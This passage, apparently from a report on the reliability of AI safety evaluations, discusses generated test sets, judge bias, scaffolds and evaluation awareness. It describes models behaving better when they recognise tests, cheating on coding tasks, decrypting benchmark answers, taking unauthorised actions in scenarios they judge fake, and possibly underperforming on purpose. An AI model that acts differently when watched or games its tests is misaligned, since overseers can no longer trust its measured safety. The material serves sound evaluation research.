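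Gill and colleagues then removed invalid and ambiguous items and tested five models on the rest. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions, but the ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, the ranking changed. GPT-4o came last on the human-written questions with 69.8 per cent and first on the generated ones with 84.1, while Llama 3.3 scored almost the same on both and fell from first to third. The generated CondaQA questions were therefore a poor substitute even for ranking models, although chance may explain some of the change, because the comparison involved at most about 400 generated questions across both datasets.

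A safety test could have the same problem. If a team asks for requests that would help someone commit fraud, the generator may supply textbook cases that any well-trained chat model would refuse. Any reviewer would accept these as test items. Real users might instead include one harmful step in a long, otherwise ordinary request. Reviewing the generated items individually would not reveal that such hard cases are missing.

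Scores on a model-written test can still agree closely with scores on an established benchmark. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchMaker, a generator that checks its own answers, looks for harder questions and removes repetitive ones. Across 21 models, scores on its language test correlated 0.969 with scores on MMLU-Pro. But much the same team later used BenchMaker as the baseline for SILENCER, and there the average correlation with MMLU-Pro was only 0.68. That experiment used different generators and smaller, randomly chosen groups of reference models, so a single high correlation may not carry over to another generator or group.

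BenchMaker's evaluation also offers three ways to measure the diversity of a test set:

- Lexical diversity is the entropy of the word frequencies, which is low when the same few words keep returning.
- Semantic diversity is the average distance between items according to an embedding model.
- Behavioural diversity is the average share of tested models that pass one item in a pair and fail the other.

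Items generated from a plain prompt had lower lexical and semantic diversity than human-written items, but higher behavioural diversity. High behavioural diversity is not always good, since wrong answer keys and erratic scoring also make results differ from item to item. None of the three measures shows whether the set covers the construct.

### Crossing generators with tested models

The most direct check is to have several models write tests and give every test to every model. Suppose developers A, B and C each have a chat model that writes a refusal test, and people write a fourth test on the same topics. The table shows invented refusal rates in per cent.

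| Tested model | A's items | B's items | C's items | Human-written items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 88 | 88 | 77 |
| B | 82 | 94 | 88 | 75 |
| C | 82 | 88 | 94 | 76 |

Models B and C each score highest on their own items. Model A has the same advantage, but its raw scores don't show it because its items are harder, with an average refusal rate of 84 per cent compared with 90 for each of the other two sets. To correct for this, the evaluator takes a model's score on a test, subtracts the model's average and the test's average, and adds the overall average of the nine scores. For model A on its own items, this gives 88 − 88 − 84 + 88 = 4. For model B it gives 94 − 88 − 90 + 88 = 4, and model C's advantage is also 4 points.

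The last column shows that all three models' refusal rates are about 12 points lower on the human-written requests than on the generated ones. Comparing the generated tests with each other would not have revealed this problem.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on questions about computing, mathematics, medicine and other people's mental states. Six to eight models wrote the questions and ten to twelve answered them. Models usually did about as well on questions from their own family as on others. On English computing questions, the gaps ranged from GPT models scoring 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions to Claude models scoring 9.1 points lower on theirs. These gaps are not corrected for difficulty. The tested models as a group scored about 3 points lower on Claude's questions than on the others, which explains part of Claude's result.

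*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) likewise found no advantage for four families of models on a reasoning test. No family got the top score on its own items. However, the study's bias index compares a family with its competitors on the family's own items, so it mixes bias with ability. A weak family could benefit from its own items and still score below its competitors.

Those studies concern questions with right answers. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) is closer to safety testing, as it examines how models respond to users in emotional difficulty. Each model family kept its characteristic pattern of behaviour whichever model had written the scenarios, which is good evidence that the patterns are not an artefact of one model's writing. But the models that wrote the scenarios all used the same template, which called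 for an opening message of one to three sentences that did not say what support the user wanted. The patterns might change with users who write at length or ask for something specific.

Some safety benchmarks still rely on a single model to write their prompts. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write its prompts and tested 11 models, including two newer DeepSeek models. Another model, Hy3, wrote the rubrics and judged the replies, which keeps the generator's preferences out of the scoring. But because one model wrote all the prompts, the results can't show whether those prompts favoured or penalised the DeepSeek models.

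A team that doesn't have the resources for a full table can still use a model from a second developer to write one test set. Using two models from the same developer is a weaker check because they probably share more of their training.

### Errors that generators share

Even models from different developers are similar, because they learn from overlapping web text, and sometimes from one another's output, and because their developers train them to be helpful and polite. Using more models to write test sets averages out the errors peculiar to each model, but not the errors they share.

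Bloom's political scenarios are a small example. The four writers differed in slant and in whether they preferred opinion or policy questions. The researchers' classification also included cultural questions, but none of the four wrote many.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 users simulated by language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. If a chat model gives in to harmful requests only after a user has complained several times, even many different simulated users might all give up too early and make the model look safe.

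To detect a shared error of this kind, a team needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people wrote or that came from real conversations. The team scores it the same way as the generated sets and checks whether the models' rates and ranking stay the same. The items should match the generated ones in topic and severity, since a difference in either could explain a gap. They should also stay private to avoid contamination. Yuan and colleagues found that contamination had inflated some models' scores on published human-written benchmarks, which made their results on generated tests look worse than they were.

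Human-written items are useful for this purpose only if the evaluator reports their results separately. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of alignment under pressure, combines scenarios from Bloom, from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri and from people who drew on documented incidents. A single average over these scenarios could hide a large difference in results between the sources.

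### Expert-guided generation

Another remedy is to have people who know the setting tell the generator what to write about. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tried this with social workers in American schools, who use chatbots to think of questions that help teachers reflect on what happened in class. The experts helped refine a schema that sets out who uses the chatbot, what a good reply does, what every prompt must contain and what should vary, such as the people involved and their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote 100 prompts from the schema and, for comparison, another 100 from a two-sentence description. Both inputs included three example prompts.

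Five of six social workers preferred the prompts from the schema. Some noted that the comparison prompts often described isolated incidents, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack. These incidents were realistic, but one social worker said they would normally look for a larger pattern before consulting a chatbot. The comparison set also never mentioned a child's "brainstate", a concept from the organisation's training that its staff often use. A generator without access to that knowledge could repeat both faults across many more sets.

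Coverage rose modestly, from 0.16 to 0.23. Coverage is roughly the share of the schema's combinations of people, observations and interpretations that appear in the set. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only one of the two methods had access to the schema. Diversity did not improve. Adding example prompts reduced coverage by 3.4 per cent on average, perhaps because the generator stayed too close to them. The study covers one organisation, and each social worker read only five prompts from each method, too few to judge the variety of a set.

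Expert guidance mainly improves how the construct is interpreted and which settings are chosen, but the same model may still write all the prompts in its own style. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) starts with constructs from experts and prior research in areas such as mental health, creativity and learning, then applies the same process of scenario generation, user simulation and judging to all of them. This makes pass rates easier to compare, but an overly agreeable simulated user could distort the results in every area.

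Experts' time is probably best spent on the schema and the anchor set. Truong and colleagues found that the schema worked about as well without example prompts. A team could therefore keep its experts' prompts out of the generator's instructions and use them as anchor items. It could then have models from two or three developers write tests from the schema, and compare those tests with the experts' prompts.

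## Shared judges, answer formats and scaffolds

Suppose the team testing refusals now has two test sets written by models from different developers and an anchor set written by specialists. The chat model scores about 94 per cent on all three, so the score is unlikely to depend on one generator's vocabulary. But the same judge marked all the replies, every item had the same answer format, and the chat model received every request without the software that will surround it after release. An error from any of these sources would affect all three scores.

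### How a weak judge makes scores converge

Let s be the true share of safe replies, a the share of safe replies that the judge passes, and b the share of unsafe replies that it catches. Then

observed safe rate = s × a + (1 − s)(1 − b)

Suppose a judge correctly labels a fraction a of unsafe replies and a fraction b of safe replies on both test sets. If the true rates of unsafe replies differ by d, the observed rates differ by d(a + b − 1). A judge that catches few unsafe replies therefore makes the observed difference between test sets smaller than the true one.

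In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured a and b for 14 language models that judged feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges passed more than 96 per cent of the feedback that human experts considered valid, but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. The researchers call this agreeableness bias. It is easy to miss in overall accuracy because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that passed everything would have been right about 92.5 per cent of the time.

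If a safety judge had these error rates, a + b − 1 would be 0.21, and a chat model with true safe rates of 90 per cent on one test set and 60 per cent on another would score 94 and 88 per cent. Judging safety is a different task from judging code feedback, and a safety judge could just as well flag too many responses, but the formula would still apply.

### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

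*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separates the effects of the prompts from those of the scoring in five benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their categories of harm from AI providers' usage policies. Each has a prompt set and a scorer (a judge model with its instructions, rubric, scale and threshold).

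The researchers paired each of five prompt sets with each of five scorers and tested 13 open-source models in all 25 conditions. Four were standard chat models, three were "abliterated" versions, altered to stop them refusing, and six were fine-tuned models, some for medicine or finance. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers marked the same reply, so differences between scorers on a prompt set could not come from chance in the replies.

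The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97 per cent of the replies to its own prompts as unsafe. It uses a small, old model, ChatGLM2-6B, to check whether a reply answers the prompt to some degree. StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 45 per cent of replies to the same prompts as unsafe, HarmEval's 35, HEx-PHI's 29 and JailbreakBench's 12. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also flagged nearly everything on the other four prompt sets, so an evaluator who used it on all five would see excellent agreement between them but learn almost nothing about the models.

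HarmEval, HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT all use GPT-4o-mini as the judge model, so their spread from 29 to 45 per cent must come from the rest of the scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not vary the rubric, scale and threshold separately.

The researchers then compared how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed the scorer and when they changed the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05). The researchers call this comparison suggestive, not conclusive, because the sample is small. It doesn't establish that prompts matter less in general, but it gives teams good reason to account for error from the scorer at least as carefully as error from the prompts.

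JailbreakBench's scorer varied least from one prompt set to another, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold, which requires specific harmful details. They may be right, but stability alone is a poor reason to choose a scorer, because a scorer that flags few replies, or almost all of them, has little room to vary.

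The ranking was more stable at the extremes than in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model moved across nine positions depending on the prompts and scorer, and two other fine-tuned models moved across six. A team choosing between two reasonably safe models is usually comparing models in this middle range.

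Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked agreement by category of harm. If the benchmarks measure a category well, they should rank the models similarly on it, and these rankings should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings on different categories. The table gives the average rank correlations for six of the ten categories.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
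|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four categories passed this check, three of them by less than 0.01. Even the fraud result is modest. A benchmark's fraud ranking is similar to its rankings for other harms, so the agreement may largely reflect how willing each model is to comply with any request. The abliterated models would make this pattern especially strong.

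For privacy, a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the category. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by label, and "privacy" may be defined differently in two benchmarks. They read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found that many were borderline cases. For example, some scorers penalise a model for explaining how data breaches expose personal information, while others penalise it only if it gives step-by-step instructions. These disagreements come from different definitions of harm, so a more accurate judge model would not remove them.

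### Features of a reply that sway the judge

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models to judge which of two replies was safer and found that apologies influenced many of the models. In one test, the replies were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version so often that its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

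In a more realistic test that compared pairs of replies from different models, adding an apology to all of one model's replies raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the replies shifted win rates by up to 29 points, while making replies wordier had little effect.

The judges date from 2023 and 2024 and compared pairs of replies, so current judges that score replies one at a time may behave differently. But the study shows how two common checks, repeating the task and comparing verdicts with human labels, can miss such a bias. Claude 3 Haiku changed only 0.9 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the task, yet it had the largest order effect. Larger models generally agreed more often with human labels but were not consistently harder to sway. If most safe replies in a labelled dataset begin with an apology, a judge that only detects apologies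 will agree with the labels.

Judges may also favour text from their own model, as Xu and colleagues found in translation. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) found no bias of this kind that was significant at the 1 per cent level in a test of harmful content. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 each wrote fake news and scored the harmfulness of all three models' articles from 0 to 4. Average scores differed by 0.1 to 0.3 points depending on whether the writer and the judge were the same model.

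This is a reason not to assume self-preference in every safety test, but it doesn't rule out a small bias, because the significance threshold was strict and even 0.3 points could matter. When the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), GPT-5 averaged 2.6 and Claude 4 averaged 2.7.

Excluding the judge's own model from a comparison may not remove the bias if the judge also favours models similar to itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a way to check. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to questions that also had a multiple-choice version with an answer key. The researchers could then compare each judge's marks with the models' actual accuracy. A safety team can do the same with items that have a checkable result, such as whether a reply contains a memorised address.

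### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges is only an improvement if its members make different mistakes. By the same correction as for test items that share a template, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges' choices between pairs of replies with reference labels. They created ten judges by giving each of five small open-weight models two styles of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate on RewardBench, a general test of judges, averaging 92 per cent, but their errors were more strongly correlated, at 0.56.

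On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, those three models were right 71 per cent of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so the panel was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less often than its average member.

Faulty labels could explain some of this correlation. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that chooses the better reply counts as making the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 per cent of the labels hardly affected the correlation among the ten small judges. But those judges made far more errors than judges that are right 92 per cent of the time, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation less.

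Unanimity among judges is also weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using 100 human labels per item as the standard. On the main dataset, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Human readers also disagree on many of the items, so verdicts may be more reliable in clear-cut safety cases, though perhaps not in borderline ones.

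Researchers disagree about which kind of variety among judges helps most. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations labelled products for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which suggests adding new families before new prompts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers, but so did models that were both accurate. Changing the provider made almost no difference for the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested on RewardBench, where errors correlated at 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

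Combining strong and weak judges increased independence more. The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench. On the safety comparisons, adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 2.0 to 3.1 and its majority-vote accuracy from 67 to 71 per cent. On RewardBench, however, the panel of three frontier models from different companies was more accurate than the mixed panel. Weak judges make many errors that strong judges don't, so adding them makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

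Majority voting is particularly unhelpful against agreeableness because most judges share the bias. In the study of code feedback, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19 per cent of invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges called it invalid raised this to 31 per cent, while the panel still passed 95.5 per cent of valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

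### Answer formats and scaffolds

AI products often place a model inside a scaffold, software that controls what prompts the model receives and how its outputs become a final answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, in 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

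In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras presented 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Two sets of items, MMLU and a quiz about how AI models work, were unrelated to safety. The table gives the percentages of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
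| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Safety scores therefore changed by about 5 to 20 points on the same items, and the ranking of models changed too. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice format, scoring 57 per cent against 42 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led by 75 per cent to 60 in the open-ended format. A team that wrote ten multiple-choice tests of sycophancy could find GPT-5.2 ahead on all of them.

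These differences can't be attributed to format alone, because the scorer changed with it. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The models may flatter users less when they write freely, or the judge may be more lenient than the answer key. The opposite result on MMLU doesn't show which explanation is right, because the judge had a different rubric for each benchmark. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole measurement procedure and not to the models' underlying safety.

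To separate the effect of the scorer from that of the answer format, a team could write out each multiple-choice answer as a sentence and score it with the judge used for the open-ended replies. If the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended results stays the same, the change of scorer is not its main cause. The judge could still score short and long answers differently, so people should label a sample of both.

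Two of the three scaffolds had little effect on average, each lowering the overall safe rate by 0.8 points. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other added a critic that reviewed the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split a question into sub-questions, had the model answer them separately, and combined the answers. It lowered the safe rate by 7.3 points.

Part of that drop came from a change of format. Gringras logged what the model received at each step and found that the sub-questions usually left out the answer options. In a test on 200 items, putting the options back recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

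Averages also concealed large changes in individual models. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 percentage points, but Opus 4.6's rate fell from 49 to 32 per cent and Llama 4's rose from 11 to 30 per cent.

Gringras then asked how reliably a single safety score, averaged over all benchmarks and scaffolds, would rank the models. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The calculation used only five models, so the score's reliability could be anywhere from zero to very high. A low coefficient could also mean that bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal are separate properties. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the estimate rose to 0.58. Gringras concludes that such a score is not a defensible basis for a release decision.

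The scoring method affected other conclusions. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keywords. Four of its five exploratory findings changed substantially when a language model judged the replies instead, and one apparent 14-point drop for DeepSeek became a rise of nearly 4 points. A second language model agreed with about 95 per cent of the judge's verdicts in a sample, but the same agreement with people would have been stronger evidence, because model judges often share errors.

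Bugs can also have large effects. One answer-extraction program recorded the pronoun "I" as a chosen letter, which helped create a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks that fell to 15 points after correction. Gringras found the bug by reading raw replies. New items would not have exposed it, because the same program would have processed the replies to them.

### Running a small crossed design

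A team can cross scorers with test sets much as it crosses generators with tested models. Suppose the refusal team has three test sets of 200 requests each. It stores the chat model's replies and has every scorer mark the same 600 replies. To see which component of the scorer matters, it changes the rubric and the judge model one at a time, holding the other fixed. The table shows invented percentages of replies marked safe.

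| Scorer | First generator | Second generator | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, original rubric | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| Original judge, new rubric | 93 | 92 | 81 |
| New judge, original rubric | 94 | 94 | 92 |

The three test sets look equivalent under the original scorer. The new rubric also counts partial help as unsafe, which lowers the score on the specialists' requests by 13 points. Replacing the judge model changes little. The agreement between test sets therefore depended on the rubric, and the team has to decide which rubric matches its definition of a refusal.

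Stored replies can't be used to compare formats or scaffolds, because both change the model's input. The team has to rerun the same items several times to average out chance, and keep the scorer fixed. It should also log the text of every call to the model, which would show whether a scaffold has dropped the answer options. To test whether surface features bias the judge, the team can add an apology to copies of 50 unsafe replies and see whether the verdicts change.

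People should then label every reply on which the judges split and a random sample of those on which they agreed, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Suppose two judges mark 1,000 replies. Both pass 850, both flag 50, and they split on the other 100. People find that 60 of the 100 split replies are unsafe, as are 45 of the 50 that both judges flagged. They also label 100 of the 850 that both judges passed and find 4 unsafe, which suggests about 34 unsafe replies among the 850. The estimated unsafe rate is (60 + 45 + 34) / 1,000, or 13.9 per cent. If the team had labelled only the splits and trusted the judges elsewhere, it would have reported 11 per cent.

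The Wilson interval for 4 out of 100 is 1.6 to 9.8 per cent, so between 13 and 84 of the replies that both judges passed could be unsafe. Because the other labels are complete, this is the main remaining uncertainty, and any further labelling should cover these replies.

The team should also report how much the judges agree beyond chance, usually as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models judge the same medical answers. Every pair of judges agreed more than 96 per cent of the time on whether an answer recommended laboratory tests or a specialist, but kappa was zero for two of the three pairs because nearly all the verdicts were "no". Two judges' verdicts on whether answers advised seeking medical care showed statistically significant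 effects of the user's writing style in opposite directions.

Human labels can also be used to correct later scores. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

s = (observed safe rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version with 14 judges and human labels for five models. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-judge veto. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which would be false if one model apologises more than another and apologies affect the judge's verdicts. The correction also magnifies errors when it relies on a single very agreeable judge. If a + b − 1 is 0.21, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate.

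If the people labelling the split cases disagree among themselves, the rubric probably leaves the boundary unclear. The team should clarify the rubric and rescore the stored replies before replacing the judge.

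## Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use. New test sets that look just as artificial will repeat this error, even if they come from different generators and use different judges and answer formats.

Consider an invented coding agent that sometimes claims to have done work it skipped. It does this in 2 per cent of the tests it recognises and 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't. If it recognises a share r of the items in a test set, the measured rate in per cent is

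2r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 8r

| Share of items recognised | Measured rate of false claims |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 90% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 0% | 10% |

Two test sets made the same way will usually be about equally recognisable, so both might give a rate of 2.8 per cent. If the agent never suspects a test in real use, its rate there is 10 per cent. If it wrongly suspects one in a share f of real tasks, the rate is 10 − 8f per cent, and the test sets understate it by 8(r − f) percentage points, where r is the share of test tasks the agent recognises as tests. With r at 90 per cent and f at 5 per cent, the gap is 6.8 points.

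In October 2025, Anthropic withheld results from tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because of this problem. The tests used scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for a crime. In the model's system card (the report that accompanies a release), quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that the model often wrote that it was in a test. The suite consisted of many variants of three core scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the tests even when it did not write this, a problem that more variants would not have fixed.

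### Four ways to measure awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

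Asking models whether they are being tested probably gives an upper bound on how well they recognize tests unprompted, because the question raises the possibility of a test. AUROC stays the same if the question makes a model equally suspicious of every transcript, but it could change if suspicion rises more for ambiguous ones. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which researchers have not tested. Results also depend on the choice of questions and transcripts. A fixed set of questions underestimated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. In a separate comparison, all six models rated real transcripts as more convincing when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's replies. Differences of this kind accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in ratings.

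A second method is to look for signs of awareness in the model's reasoning or replies. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 10 to 15 per cent of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its predecessors. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

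This method gives a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Some developers also reveal only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it.

Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe for each of six open-weight models. A probe is a simple calculation on a model's activations. They derived each one from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, every probe separated real users' prompts from those in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

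At least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to the benchmark showed no awareness of being tested, and the probe barely predicted which replies did show it, with a correlation always below 0.19. The probe's output and the awareness shown in replies are therefore not interchangeable measures. The probes may also be detecting differences in topic and style between real chats and benchmark questions.

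Anthropic uses a more elaborate method. An investigator model reads a transcript with the help of a tool that translates internal activity into text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence a substantive choice. The figures were 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Outside evaluators usually can't run this check on closed models.

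The fourth method compares test transcripts directly with real ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one of each kind, and asked it to identify the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong, so it is 50 per cent if the judge can only guess.

*Measuring eval awareness* found that judges rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second in a pair, so an evaluator should at least show each pair in both orders. The paper also found that win rates suggested far more realism than the same judges' ratings of single transcripts. The gap was 28 to 45 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

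The choice of real transcripts also matters. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 judged genuine conversations with harmful requests to be less realistic than genuine coding sessions. Even a perfectly simulated test about harmful requests could therefore appear less realistic than routine coding sessions. Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes rated real coding sessions as tests with high confidence, so f in the formula is not always zero.

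### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Only acting on it changes a safety score. An AUROC of 0.89 is evidence of recognition, and a remark such as "this appears to be a test" is evidence that the model both recognises the test and says so. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to alter the model's recognition and measure how it then behaves.

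One way to study the effect of test awareness is to intervene in a model's internal activity. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) identified activity linked to test awareness in open-weight models and strengthened or weakened it. This changed how the models behaved on safety tasks. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, another version of the study, notes that the effect differed between models. Test awareness can make a safety score too high if the model behaves better because it recognises a test, or too low if it complies with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake.

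OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable production situations. The gap was largest for the models whose outputs most often misidentified what the evaluation was testing.

The researchers then varied what they told the agents. Telling them that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the correct objective shifted scores substantially in one direction, and telling them an incorrect one shifted scores in the other. A model's guess about what a test measures may therefore affect its scores more than knowing that it is being tested.

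Another possible explanation for the first message's lack of effect is that the agents already suspected a test. The invented coding agent recognises 90 per cent of its tests. Telling it that the other 10 per cent are also tests would lower its measured rate of misbehaviour only from 2.8 to 2 per cent, even though it misbehaves five times as often when it does not suspect a test.

A small experiment on newer models did find a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task in which models tend to cheat and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line also hints at the objective,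 so the result is compatible with OpenAI's.

Models can behave badly even when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test, never said so and behaved well. In others, the model treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action. These examples come mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

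Awareness can also distort tests of what a model can do. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which would make it look more capable. A model might instead deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had a grader model review 800 transcripts of such tests of Mythos 5.1 and generally saw no signs of this. Such a review can detect underperformance only if it leaves traces in the transcript. Person-fit statistics, which flag unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, offer another check.

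### Realism in Petri

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models for a wide range of misbehaviour. An auditor model follows a seed instruction, sets up a scenario, plays the user and often makes up tool output. A judge model then scores the transcript. The tested model can notice flaws in this simulation at any point.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) distinguishes two kinds of cues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Some come from the environment, such as an implausible user or contradictory tool results. Others come from the task, such as a scenario that gives the model unusual authority or conflicting goals. An evaluator can usually remove the first kind, but removing the second may change what the test measures.

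The release introduced a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite of any that seem unrealistic. The developers also rewrote the seed instructions, adding concrete details and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the two measures together cut verbalised awareness by a median of 47.3 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the classifier alone and 21.7 per cent for the new seeds alone.

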